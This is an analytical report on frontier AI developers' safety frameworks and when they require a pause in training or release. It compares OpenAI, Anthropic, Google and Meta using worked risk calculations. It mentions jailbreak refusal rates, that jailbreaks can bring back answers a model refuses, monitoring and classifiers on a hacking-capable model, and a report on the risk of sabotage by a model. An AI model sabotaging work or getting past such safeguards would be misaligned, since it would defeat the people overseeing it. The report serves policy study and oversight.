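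OpenAI divided access to its Astra model, released in September 2026, by function. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's most capable broadly deployed model and the first at its highest level of hacking ability. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. The Daybreak Blue programme would later extend that access to more defenders.

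Everyone else gets a version with stronger refusals, classifiers that detect hacking, and monitoring. On OpenAI's own set of attempted jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another layer would have to catch the remaining one in twelve or so. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. It also admits that the checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work that has little to do with security.

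These limits do not make stolen weights any less dangerous. The hacking scores OpenAI published for Astra are for the configuration available to users with Daybreak Blue access, not the default one, so anyone who gets around the restrictions could use the same ability. OpenAI also added protection and encryption for the weights when it first suspected that Astra might reach this level.

Restricted access still lets defenders find and repair flaws before most attackers have an equally good tool, and it lets the developer withdraw access if something goes wrong.

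### What redesign does to the risk estimate

In the invented example, the yearly risk of catastrophe was 0.00027, nearly three times the developer's tolerance of 0.0001. Suppose filtering makes stolen or insider access ten times less likely to end in catastrophe. To be cautious, suppose also that it doesn't reduce the risk from customers, who can supply the missing material themselves.

| Route | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after |
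|---|---|---|
| Customers using the product | 0.00004 | 0.00004 |
| Theft of the weights | 0.0002 | 0.00002 |
| Insiders | 0.00003 | 0.000003 |
| Total | 0.00027 | 0.000063 |

The developer is now within its tolerance, although theft is no less likely. It would still miss the stricter target of 0.00005, which leaves a margin for error.

The tenfold reduction is the weak point, because it assumes that few thieves retrain the model. Let *s* be the share of the original theft risk that comes from thieves who would fully restore the knowledge. The yearly risk from theft is then

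0.0002 × (*s* + 0.1 × (1 − *s*))

Misuse by customers and insiders uses up 0.000043 of the tolerance, which leaves 0.000057 for theft. The total stays within the tolerance only if *s* is below about 0.21, which means that about four fifths or more of the danger from theft must come from thieves who would fail to retrain the model. That is hard to believe when retraining costs a few thousand dollars or less.

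The assumption is more plausible for insiders, since most employees can send requests to a model but cannot retrain it. Filtering is therefore a good reason to worry less about ordinary staff, but it does not justify postponing work on security.

### When redesign amounts to stopping

A redesign amounts to stopping when the new model is no better for its intended users than one they already have. Filtering out detailed virology would leave a general assistant suitable for nearly all its customers, but it would defeat the purpose of a model for vaccine laboratories. Rathi and Radford's filtered models scored close to guessing on medical licensing questions, which was the intended result of the experiment but would make a model unfit for use in a hospital.

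To keep a model from helping with hacking, a developer might have to remove so much programming ability that few customers would want it. The developer would probably do better to keep the model intact, release it only to a small group of defenders, and admit that everyone else will have to wait. If access never widens beyond a few dozen testers, the developer has effectively cancelled the product for the public.

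The timing of a redesign matters as much as the method. A developer that filters its training data only after training a model has to pay for a second run and still delete or protect the old weights, because the new model doesn't make them safer. NIST notes that early design choices can lower risk in every product that others later build on a model. A developer that filters from the start can release the general model first and add a specialist version once it has a secure place to train one.

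## What do developers' safety frameworks say must lead to a stop?

A developer's safety framework should state in advance when redesigning a model is not enough and work on it has to stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of twelve companies and treats withholding a release and halting development as separate commitments. Both apply when a dangerous ability appears before adequate safeguards are ready, but only halting development keeps more dangerous weights from being created.

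The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, and the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

| Framework | What triggers the rule | What has to wait | Does theft count? | Do insiders count? | How firm is the wording? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
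| OpenAI, High level | The model significantly increases existing dangers | Release | Yes, security rules apply during development | Only in the security rules | Firm, but OpenAI judges what is sufficient |
| OpenAI, Critical level | The model creates a new kind of threat | Development and release | Yes | Yes, explicitly | "Halt further development", listed among guidelines |
| Anthropic | No fixed trigger, apart from promises that depend on rivals | Whatever its leaders decide | Yes, in its risk assessments | Mainly in its recommendations on automated research | Firm about reporting, but only "strongly consider" about pausing |
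| Google, misuse | The model reaches a dangerous capability level | Release if product safeguards are weak, development too if security is | Yes, with exceptions | Only through security | Conditions for continuing, with room for judgement |
| Meta | The model would substantially contribute to a catastrophe | Development and release, until Meta has validated safeguards | Yes, through security measures tied to the risk level | Meta promises to report on protection against them | Conditions for continuing |

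### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each kind has two thresholds, and both lead to specific commitments, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new version.

| Ability | High | Critical |
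|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Give a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Hacking | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
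| AI self-improvement | Help as much as a skilled mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Do research better than any human scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI's framework requires it to protect the weights of a model at the High level during development, but requires safeguards against misuse only before external release. OpenAI can therefore train a High model that any customer could jailbreak if it were released, and let its staff use it. If the dangerous ability is hacking, large-scale internal use also requires safeguards, but these are meant to stop the model from acting harmfully on its own. An employee who wanted to use the model for an attack would face only whatever security and monitoring OpenAI had set up for other reasons.

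The rules are much stricter at the Critical level. OpenAI must have safeguards during development even if it never plans to release the model, and they must withstand malicious people inside and outside the company. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI says that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model during development. The sensible reading is that development stops while there is no standard, and afterwards continues only if the safeguards are good enough. Without this second requirement, OpenAI could end the halt by writing a standard before it had built safeguards that met it. OpenAI both writes the standard and judges whether it has met it.

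When OpenAI published the framework, it had no Critical model and expected to update the text before it had one. In August 2026, it said it was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. But when OpenAI designated Astra as Critical for hacking on 1 September, it still linked to the April 2025 announcement. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten framework by the end of that month.

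OpenAI also seems to interpret "halt" fairly narrowly. In August, when it thought Astra might be Critical, it paused much of its work on the model but let some training and testing continue under stricter security (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026).

Under its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI rated a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, both without and with safeguards. It could release the model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that rating was high or lower. In 2025, OpenAI called rerunning tests of dangerous abilities on a model with safeguards a "flawed approach". A model that has learned to refuse will score badly on a weapons test even if a simple jailbreak would bring back the answers, so the rating with safeguards could make a poorly protected model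 look safe.

OpenAI now examines each safeguard separately, which probably measures the risk better, but it no longer gives a rating that outsiders could compare directly with the rule. It also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, so an extreme ability to manipulate people could have halted a model's development under the 2023 rules but would not under the current ones.

### Conditions for continuing

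Google's main rule lists the conditions under which the risk is acceptable and work can continue. If a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google must judge both its deployment safeguards and its security. The safeguards must have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, but Google requires this only for external deployment, "not internal deployment or further development". Security must be adequate for both external deployment and further development.

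If Google's filters are not ready when a model reaches the threshold, Google has to delay the release but can keep training the model and using it internally. If its security is not ready, training should wait too. But Google can satisfy the security condition by reaching its recommended level, deciding that its present security is adequate (for example, because it matches the protection of similar models elsewhere), or concluding that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

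For models that can speed up or automate AI research, Google also requires deployment safeguards before "high-risk" internal use, because such a model could cause severe harm without leaving the company. The same reasoning applies to an employee who asks an unfiltered model for help with a weapon, but Google's misuse rule doesn't cover that case.

Stating the conditions under which a risk is acceptable leaves open what the company will do if they are not met. Google's first framework, from May 2024, was more direct. It said that if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Google would put further deployment or development on hold, or take other steps to keep the model from becoming too dangerous. That also left room for judgement, since Google could choose other steps instead of a hold.

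Meta's wording has changed in a similar way. In its first framework, published in February 2025, Meta wrote that it would stop development if a model reached the critical risk level and Meta could not mitigate the risk. In the second version, the corresponding sentence no longer mentions stopping. Meta instead writes that it "will implement the measures outlined in Table 1", so the consequence now depends on the table.

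Meta also changed its test for critical models. In 2025, a model was critical only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of Meta's catastrophe scenarios. That test was very hard to meet, because almost any alternative tool could mean that the model wasn't unique. Meta now asks whether the model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario. It has also added loss of control over an AI system to the dangers it considers, alongside hacking and chemical and biological weapons. The new version should therefore cover more models, but it is less direct about what happens to them.

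If a model would contribute substantially to a catastrophe, Meta says it would deploy or develop the model "when safeguards are defined, implemented, and validated". This is more demanding than Google's rule in one respect, because development has to wait for safeguards of every kind, not just security. But "when" could mean "only after", which would require a stop if the safeguards were never ready, or it might only describe the order in which Meta expects to do things.

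Anthropic has moved furthest from an automatic stop. Its policy separates what the company plans to do at each capability threshold from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations usually require a "strong argument" that a model will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. The company's own plans consist of specific protections, research projects and reports, and none of them requires Anthropic to stop if the argument fails. It says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally, and the goals in its published safety roadmap are "not hard commitments".

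Anthropic follows a procedure rather than a fixed rule for when to stop. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report in which it estimates the risk remaining after safeguards, considers whether it has met its own recommendations for the industry, and explains whether the benefits justify the risk. It can proceed with a model that falls short of those recommendations, but it has to say so publicly.

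Anthropic can still pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, as it clarified in April 2026, and the July version of its framework says that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. It has since delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to work on safeguards, according to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. However, a company needs no framework to pause voluntarily, and the purpose of a written promise is to make it stop when it would rather continue.

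### What other developers promised

Other companies wrote shorter rules in 2024 and 2025. Microsoft's is among the broadest. If the company finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will pause both development and deployment until its safeguards are sufficient. Amazon promised not to deploy a model that exceeds its thresholds without appropriate safeguards.

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, restricts deployment if its deployment safeguards fall short, and pauses further development of the model's abilities if its security falls short. METR drew the same distinction in its bioweapon example in 2023. G42's rule is easier to apply than Microsoft's because it specifies which failure leads to which stop.

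Two companies set numerical thresholds. xAI's 2025 framework allowed deployment only if a model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. Magic, a small company that builds AI for programming, promised in 2024 that once its models scored above 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a public programming test, it would have a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities and planned safeguards before substantial further development.

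Anyone with access to the model and the questions could check numbers like these, but a number can measure the wrong thing. A model just inside xAI's limit would still answer two or three of every 50 restricted questions, and a determined attacker with a jailbreak might get many more answers. Magic's number is a general programming score, which has little to do with weapons. But it is easy to measure and would probably rise before the dangerous abilities appeared, so the company can use it to decide when to start looking for them.

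### How the same model would fare

Suppose a developer discovers partway through training that its model could replace the few hundred specialists who know how to create a new biological weapon. With the model's help, a well-funded team of recent graduates could do the work from start to finish. The developer has good filters for customers, and its security is around SL3, enough to stop criminal groups but not leading states.

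OpenAI would have to treat this as Critical and halt further development until it had specified what safeguards such a model needs. It could then continue only if those safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of theft and insider abuse during training.

Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at SL4, which this developer lacks. But Anthropic itself plans to extend its current protections to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share its findings with policymakers. It could keep training if its leaders thought the benefits justified the risk. If its next risk report covered this model, the report would have to discuss the missing security.

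Google has no separate threshold for new weapons, so it would apply its ordinary threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which calls only for SL2+. Training could continue, and good filters might be enough to allow release. Meta would have to decide whether SL3 counts as a validated safeguard against the attackers in its scenarios, who include states.

The same discovery could therefore stop training at OpenAI and leave it running at Google, with Anthropic and Meta free to go either way.

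Suppose instead that the model could only help novices make known weapons, and that security is excellent but the filters are poor. Google and OpenAI would have to hold back the release but could continue training. Anthropic plans to maintain filters at least as good as its current ones, so releasing the model to the public would break its plan. Meta's wording is the strictest here if "when" means "only after", because both development and release would have to wait for better filters.

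Giving a thousand employees unfiltered access to a model would probably not be enough to make any of the four developers stop. Google exempts internal use from its misuse safeguards, and OpenAI requires such safeguards at its High level only before external release. Anthropic attaches its recommendation on malicious insiders to its threshold for automated research. Meta promises to assess the catastrophic risk from internal use regularly and, "as appropriate", give authorities a summary, but neither step requires it to stop. Only OpenAI's Critical level clearly requires protection against insiders when a model is dangerous because it could help build weapons.

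### What would oblige a company to stop, and who would know

None of the four frameworks makes a stop follow directly from a measurement. This is a weakness by the UK government's 2023 standard, under which people with the same information should agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

OpenAI comes closest to setting a fixed trigger in advance. Before it runs the tests, it sets "indicative thresholds", which are test scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability level. A high score leads to a review, but the review may find that the model hasn't reached the High or Critical level, because the final decision rests on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

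Testing also has to happen early enough to trigger a stop. OpenAI tests every leading model it plans to release, but it tests checkpoints during training only if it forecasts that a severe risk could arise before release. If the forecast underestimates the risk, a model could reach the Critical level before OpenAI has tested for it.

Google defines "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a dangerous level before its next full assessment. When a model reaches one, Google must analyse the risk and prepare a response. If Google concludes that the model is still far from the dangerous level, the response may include changing the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the original threshold was too low, but an outsider could not tell whether Google changed it for that reason or because the result was inconvenient.

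Anthropic's threshold for automated research is fairly precise, but it is still hard to observe whether it has been met. Anthropic would consider it met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled and AI doing the research was a plausible cause.

Anthropic illustrates the second condition with a calculation. If computing power and better methods each improve results threefold in a normal year, together they make training 3 × 3 = 9 times as effective. At double the pace, the company would make two normal years of progress in one, so training would become 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective, rather than 18.

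Anthropic cannot decide from the number alone. It has to compare progress with the fastest extended progress it has observed without significant help from AI, over at least three generations of models. It then has to judge whether the acceleration came from AI or from hiring more people and buying more chips. Outsiders can see the released models but not most of the data needed for this judgement.

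Outsiders may also learn of a crossed threshold only when the company announces it. In November 2026, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report, said that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. If that is right, the public learned of it from Anthropic rather than from any outside measurement.

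Most of what companies publish accompanies a release. OpenAI promises to describe its test results and reasoning for "major deployments", and Meta publishes a report with each leading model it releases, including the risk level it assigned and why. These reports can reveal that a company released a model with doubtful safeguards, but they reveal much less about a model whose training the company should have stopped, because it may not release that model for months, if ever.

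Anthropic's risk reports are broader, since they also cover some internal models. If a report covers a model over the automated research threshold and leaves out a lot of important information, at least one outside reviewer has to see nearly all of it and publish a critique of Anthropic's reasoning, including any disagreements. This is probably the best check an outsider gets under any of the four frameworks, but it comes after the decision. Anthropic asks for the review within 30 days after the reviewer receives the report, and the reviewer can't order a pause.

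Within the companies, the people responsible for the product usually make the decisions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or someone he chooses makes the final decision and can act without the group. The company's leaders also appoint the group's members. Under the framework, if the safeguards are inadequate, the group recommends better ones or different deployment conditions, and keeps its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

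At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide together. Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk assign a model's risk level, and either can ask for more safeguards or approve deployment. At both companies, vague rules matter more than they would if an independent judge applied them, because the company that stands to lose from stopping also interprets the rules.

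### Precise rules or room for judgement

Critics say that companies appear to keep their commitments but have removed what made them binding. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on the blog thezvi, reports complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. He says that the third version of Anthropic's policy abandons the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. He also says that a separate compliance document, which Anthropic wrote to supplement the policy, has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

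Amodei replied by listing things Anthropic had done at its own expense, including strictly filtering biology requests and delaying Mythos. That is a fair answer to the charge that the company does not care about safety, but not to the complaint about wording. Past restraint is evidence about the people now in charge, while a commitment is supposed to hold even if they leave or the next delay costs much more.

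The developers mainly argue that nobody can yet write good rules in enough detail. Anthropic says it cannot specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. Google says its assessments often involve some subjective analysis because the science is still developing, and it wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk. OpenAI treats any single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, since users may later find ways to get more out of the model. On that view, developers who relied on a fixed score could release a dangerous model as easily as hold back a safe one.

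Anthropic's first year with a precise policy partly supports this argument. In October 2024, Anthropic listed several ways it had not met the letter of its 2023 rules. It had completed one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, using the extra time to improve them. It had replaced some of the named test tasks with better ones. The 2023 rules also assumed that tests could give warning before a sixfold increase in the effective scale of training, but the company's methods could not make such confident predictions. Anthropic judged that these departures had posed minimal risk, and stopping work over the three-day delay would probably not have made the world safer.

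But outsiders know about these lapses because the rules were precise enough to make a breach clear, even a delay of three days. They would not notice a similar lapse under a rule that requires a "strong argument", because reasonable people will differ over whether an argument is strong. Anthropic also responded to the late tests by extending the deadline from three months to six. It had a good reason, which was to avoid rushed tests, but the change shows how a company that judges its own compliance can resolve a conflict with its own rule by relaxing the rule.

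Judgement can also make a company more careful than the rule requires. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold at which AI could do the work of an entry-level researcher. But it admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which a test score applied mechanically would have given it no reason to do.

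The argument for flexibility is stronger for some parts of a framework than for others. A developer would find it hard to specify now how good a filter against biological misuse must be in three years. It could much more easily commit to pausing training for a month if a model passes a named test, showing the results to someone outside the company during that month, and publishing its reasons for resuming. If the test turned out to be a poor one, the mistake would delay training by a month, and the company could replace the test afterwards. None of the four frameworks contains a rule like this for misuse.

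Anthropic partly agrees with the critics. It acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate. It is also extending its policy work from dangerous models to the speed of AI research, and plans a framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

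OpenAI has proposed a more measurable kind of threshold. On 30 November 2026, it called for common limits that developers would cross only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards, as News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. For the first limit, it suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests. Companies could compare their models' perplexity on the same texts. However, the proposal is mainly about whether people can monitor and control very capable systems. Perplexity on ordinary text roughly indicates a model's capability, but it doesn't measure whether the model can help make a weapon or could be stolen, so a halt rule for misuse would still need its own tests.

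## Should a developer stop if its rivals do not?

A developer that stops alone loses customers, income and influence, and another developer may build an equally dangerous model a few months later. Anthropic gave this as its main reason for dropping its promise to pause. Anthropic and OpenAI have both set out what happens to their commitments if a competitor builds a dangerous model with weaker safeguards.

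### How Anthropic's promise changed

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to. Its partners would keep access to existing models during a pause. In a footnote, it wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make such a risk acceptable from its own. The one exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it would soon cause a global catastrophe, which AI might help prevent.

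Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement supporting the UK government's approach, described the company's policy as a set of protocols "that we are unilaterally adopting". It called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part.

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that the second version of the policy made the exception much wider. Under the May 2025 text, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. This exception was also in a footnote, while the summary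 at the front still described a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic kept its existing protections but changed how it sets future ones. Williams and Freund explain that the company used to start from strong safeguards, which it could relax if competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. In April, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic may also consider pausing in situations its written commitments do not cover.

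### When Anthropic would still have to wait

Appendix A of the July 2026 policy, version 3.4, lists what Anthropic will do in three situations involving competitors. Only the first two can require a delay.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Limit on the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained | The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
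| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs | One competitor with weak safeguards is enough to cancel it |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Anthropic will not necessarily delay anything |

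"Highly capable" here covers only models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. That leaves a large gap for the misuse of weapons knowledge. Neither promise to delay would apply to a model that could guide a team to a new biological weapon but could not automate AI research, even if Anthropic were years ahead of everyone else.

The first promise also weakens during a delay, because rivals catch up. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead, considers a lead of less than two months insignificant, and loses a month of its lead for every month it waits. The promise would lapse after four months. That might be long enough to finish a filter or an audit. But if the missing safeguard is SL4 security, and reaching it takes three years, Anthropic could resume work long before it was ready.

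Neither promise covers the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which a competitor is close behind and has poor safeguards. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. If it considers the risk from the whole industry high but continues partly because its own marginal risk is low, it must still compare its models and safeguards with competitors' in its risk report and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on policy changes, must both approve the report.

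### The argument against stopping alone

Anthropic argues that the total risk from AI depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused could also no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

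When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic explained why it no longer expected others to follow its example. It had originally planned to use each capability threshold to persuade other companies and governments that the danger was real and that they should act too. But the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but that did not settle the question either, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

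Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped and focused more on competitiveness than on safety. A single company might be unable to build some of the safeguards for more dangerous models, as RAND had said of SL5. Under the old policy, a pause could therefore have lasted for years, with no agreement among other developers to end it.

Defenders of the change add that a company pausing alone may look alarmist, while its rivals find it easier to raise money and hire researchers. Some companies just behind the leaders would take advantage of the pause. A developer that is still ahead may also be more persuasive when it asks everyone to slow down, because nobody can accuse it of trying to hold back competitors it cannot beat.

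They also think the old promise gave the company's staff a reason to find that a model had not crossed a threshold, because admitting that it had could stop the company's work. Under the new policy, the company can say that a model is dangerous without having to stop. This makes it easier to be honest, but it also makes the admission less useful to the public, because the company doesn't have to act on it.

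### Objections to the change

Williams and Freund worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have damaged its reputation and might have led regulators to intervene. Actually pausing would have credibly signaled danger. They doubted that there would be the same reaction if Anthropic published a report in which it admitted a high risk and then justified a release.

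They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more about their risks. Eleven other companies had adopted frameworks since Anthropic published its first one, and many had modelled theirs on it. Williams and Freund argue that if no company can safely act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. It could also have made more promises that do not depend on rivals, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before it deploys a model above a certain level of ability.

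Their overall view of the policy became more favourable as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred that it admit this openly rather than make a promise it would not keep. They also valued the new risk reports.

Other critics were less forgiving. A complaint on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog was that Anthropic had abandoned a unilateral commitment. This matched the experience of people who said employees had repeatedly told them the policy bound the company. Some said that people had chosen jobs partly because of that promise. These critics argued that if a company's leaders can rewrite a commitment when it becomes inconvenient, it only ever described their current intentions.

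Defenders replied that a new kind of policy was bound to change, that this revision took about a year of work, and that early proposals for such policies already included escape clauses. The Carnegie Endowment's 2024 paper, for example, suggested that a company might stop following its commitments if a developer that had not made such commitments was close to building more capable models.

This reply works better for the later versions of Anthropic's policy than for the first. The broad exception was in the footnotes from October 2024, but a footnote in the 2023 version rejected almost the same reasoning. Critics therefore have good grounds to say that Anthropic changed its position on rivals rather than just making an old condition more visible.

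Another objection is that a developer is careful only if it acts carefully. One that matches its least careful rival's speed without the safeguards its own model needs may no longer count as careful, and the world would then lose less if it fell behind. The argument for continuing is stronger if the company can point to current differences from its rivals, such as filters that are far harder for attackers to defeat. Good intentions are much weaker evidence, especially from a company that earns more by continuing.

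Critics also said that Anthropic treated political support for a slowdown as outside its control. A leading developer can influence that support by saying prominently that companies should not decide these matters alone. Anthropic's defenders pointed to its published recommendations for the industry and its plan to disclose where its own safeguards fall short of them.

### What OpenAI would do if a rival released a dangerous model

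In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It attached four conditions:

- It would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had actually changed.
- It would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It would assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
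- It would still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI therefore starts from a strict rule and may relax it, as Anthropic did before 2026. Outsiders can also observe a release more easily than a lead over competitors, because they can test how well the released model's safeguards work.

The conditions limit how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but the fourth sets a low minimum. On a hypothetical scale from 0 to 10, if a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards at 2, OpenAI could lower its own from 8 to 3 and still be more protective. The third condition might prevent this, since a drop that large could add to the overall risk. But OpenAI would make that assessment itself, and it could argue that the drop would add little risk because most attackers would use the rival's model anyway.

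The clause may change, because OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August. OpenAI (2026) had said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach, in a separate document on legal requirements. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. A competitor without such monitoring avoids that overhead, so OpenAI has a commercial reason to care what others do even when it is not pausing anything.

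### Testing the argument with numbers

Whether stopping alone helps depends on how rivals respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that if the leading developer continues, its model will add 1 unit of catastrophic risk over the next two years and its rivals' models will add 4, for a total of 5.

If the leader stops, its own unit of risk disappears, but the rivals' risk grows by *x* because they gain customers and money and can no longer learn from the leader's safety research. The total is 4 + *x*, so stopping helps if *x* is below 1. The leader should therefore continue only if stopping would make its rivals' models more than 25 percent more dangerous.

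Nobody has measured *x*, and Anthropic has not published an estimate. Its argument is plausible when the leader contributes a small share of the danger, because even a modest reaction from rivals could outweigh the benefit of stopping. It is less plausible when the leader's model is much more dangerous than the others. If the leader added 3 units of risk and its rivals 2, stopping would reduce total risk unless the rivals' risk rose from 2 to 5 or more. Anthropic's promise in Appendix A to delay while it has a significant lead fits this reasoning, but it covers only models that can automate research.

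So far, the example assumes that the rivals' risk comes entirely from their own work. Suppose instead that 2 of their 4 units of risk come from weights stolen from the leader. A state might run the stolen model for its own attacks or use it to develop a more powerful one. If the leader never trains the model, there is nothing to steal, and those 2 units disappear along with the leader's own risk.

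| What the leader does | Total if rivals steal nothing | Total if 2 of the rivals' units come from stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | 5 | 5 |
| Trains the model but withholds release | 4 + *x* | 4 + *x* |
| Does not train the model | 4 + *x* | 2 + *x* |

The middle row assumes that the leader's own unit comes entirely from customers. With theft in the picture, not training the model helps if 2 + *x* is less than 5, so *x* only has to be below 3. Withholding release helps only if *x* is below 1, as before, because a thief can still take the model. The general rule for not training is that it helps when

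*x* < leader's own risk + rivals' risk from stealing its model

Poor security weakens a leading developer's argument that it must keep building better models because its rivals are reckless. If those rivals can steal each new model, they get every improvement the developer makes, without the developer's safeguards.

Better security strengthens the case for continuing. If the leader could make theft nearly impossible, the threshold for *x* would fall from 3 back to about 1. A company that considers its lead important to safety should therefore be unusually willing to spend money and some time on protecting it.

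Anthropic's 2026 policy is hard to reconcile with this. In 2025, Anthropic expected to require protection against state-level thieves before it trained or deployed a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress. Since version 3.0 of the policy, it has only recommended such protection to the industry as a whole. Defenders of the change say that no leading company could plausibly achieve this protection within about two years without a long pause or a slowdown nearly as severe. They may be right, but then Anthropic also cannot assume that its rivals won't obtain the technology behind its lead.

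The length of the stop matters too. A delay of a few weeks gives rivals little time to gain customers or catch up, so *x* should be small. If the leader uses those weeks to improve its security or filters, it may also lower the risk from its own model for as long as people use it. A stop of several years is a much larger gamble, because open-weight models are only months behind and the developer would almost certainly lose its lead.

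### Proposals to slow down together

If rivals slow down as well, *x* becomes negative, and the main argument for continuing disappears. In 2026, several people and companies argued for a mutual slowdown, including in the July letter "Pacing the Frontier".

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) describes the three steps he proposed: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment. Both companies committed only to letting in evaluators, which a company can do without waiting for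 its competitors. The hardest part, an agreement on pace, remained open.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was less enthusiastic. He implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Individual delays can work well if every developer with a dangerous model is willing to accept one, but they don't solve Anthropic's problem of what to do about a developer that refuses.

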